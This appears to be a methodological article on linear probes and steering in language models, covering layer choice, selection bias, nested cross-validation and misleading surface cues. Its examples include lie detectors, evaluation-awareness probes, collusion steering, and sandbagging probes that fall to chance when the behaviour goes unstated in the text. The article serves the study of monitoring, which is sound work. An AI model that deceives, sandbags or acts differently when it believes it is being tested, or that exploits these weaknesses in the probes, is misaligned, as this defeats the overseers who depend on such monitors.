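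Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute this to d describing a single axis, while a probe can combine weak signals from many dimensions. A linear probe also scores examples along a single axis, w, but logistic regression can choose w to cancel noise that is correlated across dimensions. The difference of means ignores those correlations.

Suppose one dimension of the activation averages +0.5 for positive examples and −0.5 for negative ones. Its noise has two parts, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3. The difference-of-means direction lies along this dimension, so d is 1/√(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96 and the AUROC is 0.75.

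Now suppose a later layer has a second dimension that contains the same large noise and its own small noise, but no information about the concept. Its average is the same in both classes, so the difference-of-means direction ignores it and d stays at 0.96. A trained probe can subtract the second dimension from the first, which removes the large noise:

d along (first − second) = 1 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 2.36

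The AUROC along this new direction is 0.95, so the probe is much better than at the earlier layer, even though d along the difference of means has not changed.

The four models differ in how much a trained probe gains over the difference of means. The table gives d at each model's best probe layer, the AUROC that d would imply if the scores were normally distributed, and the probe's cross-validated AUROC.

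| Model and dataset | d | AUROC implied by d | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 400 posts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 400 posts | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, 400 posts | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 400 posts | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 600 posts | 2.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 600 posts | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, 600 posts | 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
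| Gemma-3-4B, 600 posts | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

For the Qwen and Llama models, the AUROC implied by d is fairly close to the probe's. In Qwen3-0.6B on the smaller dataset, the implied AUROC is higher, probably because d is in-sample and the probe's score is not. Gemma is an exception, because it ranks last by d on both datasets but has the best probe on one and almost the best on the other.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma spreads information about self-harm across many dimensions. A few dimensions with very large variance could produce the same result, since logistic regression can give them little weight. There is some reason to suspect this, since the two class averages were 6,767 units apart in Gemma on the larger dataset, compared with 3.1 in Llama 3.2-1B on the smaller one. Rescaling each dimension before computing d would help distinguish the two explanations.

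The study's results also give a reason not to always choose a middle layer. The best probe layer was the last one in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the second-to-last in the other two. A researcher also cannot fit a direction at one depth and use it at another. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of a model averaged 0.14 to 0.38.

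If the final detector will be a logistic regression probe, it makes sense to compare layers by the held-out scores of logistic regression probes. Held-out d is more useful when the detector will use the difference of means.

### When validation picks a very early layer

Choosing a layer by validation score can also go wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues used this method to compare ten probes for detecting lies in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They got layers 18 to 34 for eight of the probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two probes designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). For those two, they switched to layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of role-play dialogues containing lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had chosen layers the same way, but von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the switch gives these two probes an advantage over the other eight.

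A surface cue could explain the early choices. The layer-4 probe was trained on true facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The facts are the same under both instructions, so the texts differ only in the instruction. The model's attention can carry a trace of the word "dishonest" to later tokens within a few layers. If the validation examples use the same two instructions, a probe that detects this trace can reach the maximum AUROC at an early layer. Later layers can then at best tie with it, and the rule breaks ties by choosing the earliest layer.

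Von Klinski and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their results support it only in part. They note that the instruction alone predicts the label in several of the training sets. But the same rule gave layer 34 for another probe, based on work by Zou and colleagues, that used almost the same facts and instructions. That probe uses principal component analysis to find the direction of largest variation between the paired activations, while the layer-4 probe uses logistic regression, which can detect a weak signal. The cue may therefore matter only with some fitting methods.

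The explanation is even weaker for the layer-5 probe, whose direction comes from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no. Layer 32 was selected for a different single-question probe. A direct test would be to validate the probes on instructions with different wording, because a layer that only carries a trace of one word should then do worse.

Moving to later layers did not reliably improve the two probes. The table shows their AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones. In the first two tests, the false answers come from personas such as a flat-earther. The other three tests reverse a pattern that probes might detect instead of truth.

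| Test | First probe, layer 4 | First probe, layer 22 | Second probe, layer 5 | Second probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction before false answers only | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Persona instruction before all answers | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer is the more likely text | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| False answer matches the persona's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
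| False answer follows the formatting instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The later layer's AUROC is further from 0.5 in all ten comparisons, higher than the earlier layer's in five and lower in the other five. The later layers give the probe a stronger signal, but that signal is often something other than truth. In one test, the second probe at layer 36 ranked every false answer above every true one.

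Training data mattered more than depth here. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test and an earlier probe scored 0.105, although both were at layer 20. The main difference is that their own probe's training data include examples in which the false answer obeys an instruction and the true answer breaks it.

Validation scores can also be too high to distinguish between layers. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, which reuse the honest and dishonest instructions, AUROC was at least 0.996 in every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 in layers 12 and 13. Their choice of layer 12 over layer 20 was therefore based on a difference of at most 0.004. On separate role-play dialogues, the best of their five probes at layer 12 scored only 0.706. They chose the layer on training data, so the choice can't have inflated that score, but another layer might have done better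 on those dialogues. A validation set with new topics and differently worded instructions would be better for choosing a layer.

### Does separation show where to intervene?

Steering can work only if later layers still use the information it changes. The model may already have done the computation that depends on a concept by the layer where that concept is easiest to detect.

The link that Braun and colleagues found between d′ and steering doesn't settle the matter, because they compared datasets at a single layer.

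Bajwa and Poesio chose layers for detection and steering separately. To measure steering, they showed the model a dialogue without the behaviour in question, asked whether the behaviour was present, and recorded the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They then steered the dialogue's activations and calculated

effect = (steered − unsteered) / (dialogues with the behaviour − unsteered)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means the model's answers about the steered dialogues match, on average, its answers about dialogues that really contain the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio measured this effect for each layer on training data and chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

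| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best block for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best detection layer is nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block, so choosing the steering layer by probe score would have picked a layer outside that block.

The result depends on what counts as successful steering. For high-stakes situations, adding the difference-of-means direction at normal strength had an effect of 0.72 on how the model judged conversations from a separate dataset. But steering barely changed the replies the model wrote itself. Even at double strength, a second language model's average rating of how strongly the replies showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The chosen block is therefore good for changing how the model judges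 a conversation, but not necessarily for changing what it writes.

Measuring layers one at a time can also mislead a researcher who then steers several together. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio chose the block with the largest total of single-layer effects, but steering all five layers together, each at the strength used in the single-layer tests, had an effect of −0.53 on held-out examples from the training distribution. The sycophancy rating of the model's own replies rose from about 1 to 9.71, and their coherence fell to 2.88 out of 10. One likely reason is that additions to the residual stream persist. The addition at each layer was as large as the average gap between the two classes, so five additions in similar directions could move the activations several times too far.

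The collusion study's results are more consistent with choosing the layer by d, but it tested steering at only four layers. The researchers varied the steering strength and computed its correlation with profit, measured on a scale where 0 corresponds to a competitive market and 1 to a monopoly.

| Layer | Correlation of steering strength with profit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.91 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
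| 18 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| 26 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Steering raised profit in the two layers within the high-d range but not in the two outside it. But the results don't establish that layer 18 is the best layer to steer. The p-values imply only seven steering strengths at each of layers 12 and 18, and only four at layer 0. With seven strengths per layer, two correlations as far apart as 0.81 and 0.97 would arise by chance about 15% of the time. A correlation also measures how regularly profit rises with steering strength, but not by how much. At layer 18, the change was large, from 0.01 at the strongest push towards competition to 0.78 at the strongest push towards collusion, compared with 0.44 without steering.

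Better evidence for this depth comes from other models. The researchers steered five Qwen3 models at about two-thirds of their depth, without reporting a new search over layers. The correlation with profit was 0.90 to 0.95 in the four larger models and 0.69 in the smallest. Two-thirds depth evidently works for this task, though other depths might work equally well.

In the StateSwap experiments, an intervention changed the output most at layers other than the most separable ones. Gao and colleagues replaced the extra token's activation under one wording of a question with its activation under the other. Doing this across the chosen range of layers raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points in all eight combinations of model, dataset and wording. They chose the range without using the test questions, but don't report accuracy for other ranges.

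They compared how much replacing activations in different layers of Qwen2.5-7B changed its output probabilities. They measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The divergence averaged 1.00 for layers 13–15, which they describe as the peak of separation, and 1.49 for the full range of layers 11–20. It was higher, at about 1.63, both for layers 3–5 and for layers 25–28, where separation was weaker.

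Gao and colleagues still prefer layers 11–20 because the changes there were less extreme in the most affected cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since that range has ten layers and the others have three or four. The result for layers 25–28 is unsurprising because the model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's activation, so replacing that activation substitutes the other prompt's prediction. A large change there is therefore not evidence that the model uses the wording at that depth.

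In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues steered one layer at a time, without the extra token. They computed the average difference in activations between the two wordings and added a vector of length 2 in that direction, towards the wording that asks for incorrect options. They then measured accuracy on 1,015 Chinese medical questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell below 50% when they steered any of layers 13 to 17, all within the range chosen by separation. In GLM-4-9B, it fell below 50% for any of layers 13 to 24, but the chosen range starts at layer 21. Steering any of layers 26 to 35, also within that range, left accuracy above 70%.

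The GLM result resembles Bajwa and Poesio's in that the most sensitive layers mostly come before the most separable ones. But activations usually grow longer with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the activations in later layers. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this by scaling the vector to the gap between the classes at each layer. A fall in accuracy also shows only that the model is sensitive to changes at that layer, because steering can lower accuracy by damaging the model.

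Researchers can therefore use a plot of d across layers to decide where to start looking for a steering layer, but they should also search layers well before the peak. To make the final choice, they have to try the intervention and measure the behaviour it is meant to change, on examples not used to build the direction.

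## How much does choosing the best layer inflate the reported score?

Choosing the layer by its test score, rather than on separate data, raised the reported score by 0 to 4 points in the two studies of language models described below. A study of brain-signal models found increases of up to 19 points, mainly on a test set from only four people. This happens because every layer's score is partly luck, and the highest-scoring layer has usually been lucky.

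### How much luck can add

Suppose a model has 29 layers, none of which carries any information about the concept, and a researcher tests a probe at each one on 100 examples. Every probe has a true accuracy of 50%, but the measured accuracy varies with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The highest of 29 independent scores lies on average about 2.03 standard errors above the mean:

0.50 + 2.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60

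A significance test on the best layer alone misleads for the same reason. Each layer has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so the chance that at least one of 29 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%.

Scores at different layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers share much of their content and the researcher tests them all on the same examples. Suppose the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ. Each error then has a part common to all layers, with a share ρ of the variance, and a part of its own. The common part moves all layers up or down together, so it can't help one of them win. Only the layer's own part can, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error (SE). This gives

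expected inflation ≈ eₙ × SE × √(1 − ρ)

where eₙ is the average maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the expected best score for probes at chance with 100 test examples.

| Candidates | eₙ | Best score, independent errors | Best score, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 2.03 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 480 | 3.02 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

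Increasing the number of candidates from 12 to 480 less than doubles the inflation, while using four times as many test examples halves it. The formula assumes that all layers are equally good. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will be selected regardless of noise in the test scores, so the inflation is close to zero. Inflation is greatest when many layers are nearly tied.

Holding out whole topics increases selection bias because it leaves fewer independent units to test on. In the earlier example with ten topics of 100 statements, the standard error was 0.038 instead of 0.014. Choosing among 29 equally good, independent layers would then add 0.077 to the reported score instead of 0.028. Controlling for layer selection therefore matters more when a study also controls for leakage.

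Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis or double dipping, terms that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes. If a researcher picks the volumes that respond most strongly to faces and then reports their response from the same scans, the reported response is too high. Estimating the response from new data avoids this bias. In-sample Cohen's d has the same flaw, except that the reused data were used to choose a direction rather than a layer.

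### Measured inflation

Researchers can measure the inflation by comparing the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer they would have chosen without seeing the test data. The difference can overstate the effect of luck, because the layer chosen this way may really be worse.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found the smallest differences, in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 open models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, using 12 layers per model and three folds, with all of a word's examples in the same fold. For each test fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. The best layer's score was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the score from this procedure, depending on the task. This is about the size to expect, since picking the best of 12 equally good, independent layers would inflate an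 accuracy of 80% on 800 examples by 0.023.

As they acknowledge, their procedure still lets the test fold slightly influence the choice of layer. With folds A, B and C, the layer for A depends on the scores on B and C, but the probe tested on B was trained on A and C. The true inflation could therefore be somewhat larger than they measured.

Acharya and colleagues claim that one of the signals they found grows with model size, so they also had to check that layer selection had not produced this trend. In preliminary runs they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. Probing 12 layers in every model removed that advantage, and the inflation then showed no consistent increase with depth.

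Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, trained probes to predict whether a document is relevant to a search query. Their main test used 11,386 query–document pairs from 54 queries and kept all documents for a query in the same fold. They measured Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement with human judges and 1 for perfect agreement. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised κ by an average of 0.013, with a range of 0 to 0.037 across the 18 combinations of six models and three definitions of relevance.

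That increase was too small to affect their main comparison, between probes and the models' own written relevance judgements. The probe did better in 12 of the 18 combinations and the written judgement did better in the other six, whichever way the layer was chosen.

However, the two ways of choosing gave exactly the same result in six combinations, including the same spread across the five folds. This would be surprising if Bernardelle and colleagues chose a layer separately in each fold, as they describe. They may instead have chosen one layer per model by its average validation score. Some queries used to choose the layer would then also have been test queries in other folds, and the measured difference would be too small.

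#### A case in which conclusions reversed

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) reports larger differences. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the models are neural networks trained on these recordings, not language models. Jeon and colleagues probed trained and untrained versions of six models on three datasets. Across these 36 combinations, choosing the layer on test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

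Their individual results show that most of this comes from a single dataset. The table lists these results beside those from the two language model studies.

| Study and data | Test data | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues, spelling | About 800 examples per task | 0.001 to 0.019 by task | not reported by model |
| Bernardelle and colleagues, relevance | 54 queries | 0.013 | 0.037 |
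| Jeon and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease | 159 recordings from four people | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Jeon and colleagues, imagined movement, four classes | 1,152 recordings | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Jeon and colleagues, imagined movement, two classes | 2,600 recordings | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The scores are on different scales (accuracy, κ and AUROC), so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the Alzheimer's dataset stands out, and a likely reason is that it has only four test subjects. A layer that happens to suit four people can score well on all their recordings, and there is little reason for the same layer to do best on the people in the validation set.

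Jeon and colleagues also asked whether an intermediate layer beats the last one. When they chose the layer on test data, it could never score lower than the last layer, because the last layer was itself a candidate. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the last layer when selected on test data, but scored more than 0.01 below it when selected on validation data. For one model on the Alzheimer's data, the difference went from +0.006 to −0.139.

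The intermediate layer's advantage remained in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, for Jeon and colleagues' own model on the two-class movement data. The untrained version of that model had almost the same advantage, 0.183, so the advantage came from the architecture and not from training. They had also used this dataset to guide the model's design. Choosing the layer on validation data can't correct for that, because they made those design decisions before the final evaluation.

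### Choosing the layer on separate data

With enough topics, the simplest remedy is a three-way split.

1. Divide the topics into a training, a validation and a test set.
2. Fit a probe at every layer on the training topics.
3. Choose the layer with the highest score on the validation topics.
4. Score the chosen layer's probe once on the test topics, and report that score.

The validation score is inflated because it is the highest of many, so it shouldn't be reported as the result. Bernardelle and colleagues used this method for a second dataset in seven languages, with 60% of the queries for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

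With ten topics, a three-way split leaves about two for choosing the layer and two for testing, which is too few for either. Nested cross-validation uses every topic for testing while keeping it out of the choice of layer that applies to it. An outer loop holds out topics for the final score, and an inner loop compares the layers using only the remaining topics:

```
for each outer fold F (whole topics):
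    D = all topics outside F
    for each layer L:
        for each inner fold G (whole topics from D):
            fit scaling and probe at layer L on D without G
            score the probe on G
        inner_score[L] = average score over the inner folds
    best[F] = layer with the highest inner_score
    fit scaling and probe at layer best[F] on all of D
    outer_score[F] = score of this probe on F
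report every outer_score, their average, and every best[F]
```

With ten topics split into five outer folds of two topics each, and four inner folds for each outer fold, a 29-layer model requires training 5 × (4 × 29 + 1) = 585 probes. This takes little compute because the researcher runs the language model only once per example and stores the activations.

Other settings, such as penalty strength, should also be chosen in the inner loop. Bernardelle and colleagues tried 13 penalty strengths at every layer, so they had 364 candidates for a 28-layer model.

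The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well any one layer works. To get a layer for practical use, the researcher runs the inner loop once more on all topics. If the selected layers are 9, 14 and 22, either they are about equally good or there are too few topics to tell them apart. Either way, the data do not support a claim that the concept is "at" a particular layer.

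### Fixing the layer in advance

Choosing one layer before seeing any scores avoids the inflation that comes from reporting the highest score across layers, but the chosen layer may be a poor one. Averaging over a band of layers, as Frank did, reduces that risk. The choice has to be based on something other than the test data, such as results on a different model. A layer chosen because it did well on the same examples in an earlier experiment was still selected using the test data.

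Using a band of layers can also separate effects that a maximum over all layers could mix. Acharya and colleagues found that information about a word's last letter rises twice when a prompt asks for it, first at about 10% of the model's depth and again in the second half. The best layer could fall in either place. By analysing the first quarter and the second half separately, they showed that the early rise reaches a similar height in all models, while the late rise is higher in larger models.

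### Shuffling the labels and repeating the sweep

A permutation test can show whether the best layer's score is higher than chance and layer selection would produce. The test has to repeat the entire layer sweep each time the labels are shuffled, because shuffling them only at the winning layer would compare the best of 29 real scores with a single random one.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied such a test to 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 45 pairs of true and false statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each layer, Vicidomini subtracted the activation of the false statement from that of the true one and took the direction along which these differences were largest. The best AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.938, at layer 16. The test then had four steps.

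1. Swap the labels "true" and "false" at random within each pair.
2. Rerun the whole analysis at all 29 layers.
3. Record the highest held-out AUROC.
4. Do this 200 times and calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at or above 0.938) / (200 + 1).

None of the shuffled maxima reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. This is the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles, because the formula also counts the real labelling.

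The shuffled maxima averaged 0.588, and 5% of them were above about 0.664. An AUROC of 0.65 at the best layer would therefore have been weak evidence in this dataset, even though it is well above 0.5. If the 29 layers and the 90 statements were independent, the average maximum would be about 0.62. Correlation between layers probably explains part of why the observed average was lower.

These thresholds depend on the amount of data. Vicidomini reported an AUROC of only 0.638 on a mixture of 250 pairs from two public datasets, but the p-value was again 0.005.

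As with Cohen's d, most methods must be refit after each shuffle. Vicidomini's direction is an exception because swapping the labels in a pair turns a difference Δ into −Δ, which lies along the same line, so the direction stays the same apart from its sign.

A permutation test gives a p-value but does not correct the score. Subtracting 0.088 (the shuffled average minus 0.5) from 0.938 would overcorrect, because scores near 1 vary less and fewer layers have a realistic chance of scoring highest. It is also unclear how much correction 0.938 needs, because Vicidomini describes choosing the peak layer on the training folds but also defines the result as the highest held-out AUROC over all layers, which would be slightly inflated. The p-value is valid in either case if the shuffled runs followed the same procedure as the real one.

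The test doesn't control for leakage between topics either. The 45 pairs cover topics such as capitals, currencies and chemical symbols. Vicidomini kept each pair in one fold, but different pairs about capitals could be in both the training and test sets.

### Choosing and scoring on different topics

Nested cross-validation fails in different ways depending on which of its loops splits the data without grouping it by topic. Suppose layer 5 of a model mostly reflects the topic, so its probe is 95% accurate on a random split but 60% accurate on new topics. The probe on layer 20 is 88% accurate on a random split and 80% accurate on new topics.

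If the inner loop divides examples at random and the outer loop holds out topics, the researcher picks layer 5 and reports 60%. That score is accurate for new topics, but layer 20 would have done better. If the inner loop holds out topics and the outer loop doesn't, the researcher picks layer 20 and reports 88%, which is 8 points too high for new topics. The researcher picks layer 20 and reports the correct 80% only if both loops hold out topics.

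Acharya and colleagues saw leakage affect both the score and the choice of layer in an early version of their study, which used only about 100 words. Under a random split, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the most frequent letter in a word with 100% accuracy, and the best layer was layer 2. The probe had evidently memorised words, since the same ones appeared in the training and test data. With whole words held out, accuracy was 36%, barely above the 31% from always giving the most common answer. This was an underestimate, because each fold had only about 26 training words. A later version used 6,000 words, again holding out whole words, and accuracy was 85%, compared with 26% for the most common answer. The two versions also differed in the number of examples and the layers tested, so the larger vocabulary may not be the only reason accuracy rose.

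Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used separate topics for choosing the layer and scoring it from the start. They had 100 pairs of messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased and one annoyed message. For each of four models, they chose the layer using ten topics and evaluated it on the other 15.

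Their main measure was whether different topics give the same sentiment direction, rather than accuracy. They randomly split the topics into two halves, calculated a difference-of-means direction from each half, and averaged the cosine similarity between the two directions over 100 such splits. In the main analysis, which used the last token's activation, the average similarity was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

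Said and colleagues then checked how much these results depended on which 10 topics they used to choose the layer. They repeated the whole procedure for 20 divisions of the 25 topics into groups of 10 and 15. In 3 of the 80 combinations of model and division, no layer met their criteria for Yoruba. In the other 77, English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest.

The values were much less stable than the order. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 across the twenty divisions. For English in the largest Gemma model, with activations averaged over all tokens instead of taken from the last one, the main analysis gave 0.47, the lowest score of the twenty, while the median was 0.72. A study with only one division would not have revealed this instability, because the confidence intervals treat the chosen layer as fixed.

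The twenty divisions reuse the same 100 pairs, so they show how sensitive the result is to the choice of topics but don't replicate it on new data. The same three people wrote all the messages in each language, each covering different topics, so holding out a topic may sometimes also hold out a writer's style.

Using separate topics doesn't guarantee a sensible choice of layer. For one model on Yoruba, again with averaged activations, layer 2 had the highest agreement, at 0.943, but the sentiment direction there had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues had expected this kind of problem and excluded any layer where the similarity was 0.15 or more. Varying this cut-off from 0.10 to 0.25 changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 cases.

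Agreement and accuracy can also differ widely at the same layer. In the smallest Gemma model, the layer chosen for Yoruba had an agreement of only 0.10, but a logistic regression probe trained on the ten selection topics classified 62.5% of messages on the other 15 correctly. So they also chose a second layer by accuracy alone, using cross-validation on the ten selection topics, with each topic kept in a single fold. This is the inner loop of the pseudocode, with the 15 evaluation topics as a single outer fold.

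### Which scores of 480 probes are free of selection?

Published studies often involve several rounds of selection on different datasets, so some of their scores are more trustworthy than others. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates test prompts from ordinary requests. They calculated a difference-of-means direction for each of six training sets at each of 80 layers, for 480 probes in total. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions about what models know about their own circumstances. They used the same data to set the cut-off between "test" and "deployment".

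They then compared the six remaining probes on further datasets, including mathematics benchmarks and real user requests, and chose the one that generalised best. This probe had been trained on direct questions to the model about whether it was being evaluated. Finally, they applied it to four collections of prompts that other researchers use to test models for deception.

| Result | Selection that affects it |
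|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.642 to 0.829 on the Situational Awareness Dataset | Each is the best of 80 layers on the same data |
| The final probe's accuracy on the further datasets | They did not choose its layer, but helped to choose it from six probes |
| Share of deception prompts that the final probe classifies as tests (37% to 100%) | None |

The last row is free of selection, but it can't replace the first. All these prompts come from tests, so a probe that classified everything as a test would score 100%. The control data, short instructions from the Alpaca dataset, were among the datasets used to choose the probe.

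Layer selection alone can't explain the final probe's AUROC of 0.816 in the first comparison. If the 400 validation prompts were evenly split between the two classes, an AUROC of about 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.022. Even choosing the best of 80 equally good and independent layers would then inflate the score by only about 0.05.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that random directions at the same layer scored 0.517. This comparison favours the real probe, because they searched 80 layers for its best score but did no such search for the random directions. Sampling noise alone would raise the best of 80 independent random scores to about 0.57 on average, and higher if some random directions pick up a real difference such as prompt length. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same selection to their random directions as to the real ones.

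A bigger concern is the highest score, 0.829, which belongs to a probe trained on the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its training set has 280 entries, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as 70% of the relevant part. That part would therefore have 400 entries, the same number as the validation set. If the two largely overlap, most of the validation prompts were in the training data, and the score partly measures how well the probe fits prompts it was trained on. The final probe had different training data, so this doesn't affect its score of 0.816. Nguyen and colleagues could get an AUROC free of selection effects for all six probes by choosing the layers on half of the topics in the remaining 120 prompts and scoring the probes on the other half. However, with 60 test prompts, the standard error would be nearly 0.06.

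## Which misleading cues survive both controls?

A surface cue that predicts the label in every topic survives both controls. A probe that relies on it does just as well on a held-out topic, and choosing the layer on separate data doesn't help, because the cue predicts the label in both. Common examples are a prompt template, text length, punctuation, the dataset a text comes from, and words that state the answer. Finding these cues requires other tests, such as a classifier given only the text, or new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the concept.

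### Why a shared cue looks like a concept

In the earlier model of topic cues, the concept added the same vector g to every positive activation and subtracted it from every negative one, whatever the topic. A surface cue shared across topics can have the same effect, and the two can't be distinguished by the probe's scores. Suppose g has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 and no topic has a cue of its own. With enough training examples, the held-out d on a new topic is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 and the AUROC is 0.83, whether g comes from a concept or a template. A cue of length 3 would give a d of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998.

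If the activations reflect both the concept and the cue, the layer with the highest held-out d may be the one where the cue is clearest. Nested cross-validation then gives an accurate score for data that contain the cue, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects the concept or the cue.

| Cue | How it can go with the label | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Lies follow a role-play instruction, honest answers a plain question | Lies prompted with a different template |
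| Length | Positive texts are longer | A classifier given only the length; texts of equal length |
| Punctuation | Positive texts end in a full stop, negative ones in a question mark | A probe on the last token's embedding; the same ending for all texts |
| Origin of the text | Harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets | An untrained model; harmless rewrites of the harmful prompts |
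| Words that state the answer | An instruction names the behaviour | A bag-of-words baseline; removing those words |
| Style | Only the honest answers sound neutral | Test texts in other styles |

Punctuation matters most for probes on the last token, where two different final marks are enough for 100% accuracy at the embedding layer.

### Templates and length

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether a probe for deception works across subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave honest and false answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. Nyoma trained a logistic regression probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations.

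Every lie followed the same role-play instruction, which began "Let's play a fiction game", while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference instead of deception. Probes trained on geography and tested on science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits that explanation.

Nyoma then changed the template to a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one template and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within the same model and 0.821 across different models. Nyoma concludes that the signal is not an artifact of the template. Those probes used a different input (the similarity of each activation to 48 reference prompts), so the drop from 1.000 doesn't measure the template's contribution exactly. Scores this far above 0.5 still show that some signal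 transferred between templates. But both templates include a request for a falsehood, so the probes may have detected that request rather than the lie.

The lie prompts were also longer than the honest prompts, at about 73 tokens compared with 43 in one experiment. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched, and a probe trained on English still had an AUROC of 1.000 in four other languages. However, only the honest prompts contained filler, so the filler itself predicted the label in every language. The filler also affected transfer between models, since the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 with padding. A better control would include short and long prompts in both classes, so that length no longer predicts the label.

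### Words that state the answer

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Examples of such text are a system prompt that requests the behaviour and written reasoning that mentions it. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

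The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. This comparison is less direct than the filtering test, because the extra training changes the model's activations as well as its text. Still, 0.51 is practically chance, so the probe was no use for detecting sandbagging that wasn't evident from the text.

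Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in their first design for *CogBias*. Their probes were meant to detect when a prompt triggers a cognitive bias, such as an estimate pulled towards an irrelevant number, but the control prompts contained an extra instruction to think carefully and rely on facts. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B averaged more than 99% accuracy across layers on all four datasets, and on one of them the Llama probe reached 100% at layer 0. They concluded that the probes detected the instruction.

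The paper describes layer 0 as containing only token embeddings. But the last token's embedding can't reflect an instruction at the start of the prompt, so the paper's layer 0 is probably the output of the first layer. Perfect accuracy at that depth still suggests that the probe relies on a very simple cue.

In a second design, both prompts contained guidance of the same length about the same mental shortcut, one recommending it and the other warning against it. Average accuracy was still 93.8% to 99.8%, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the models encode biases. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two versions of the guidance still differ in fixed phrases, such as "do not reliably predict", that a probe can detect in every task.

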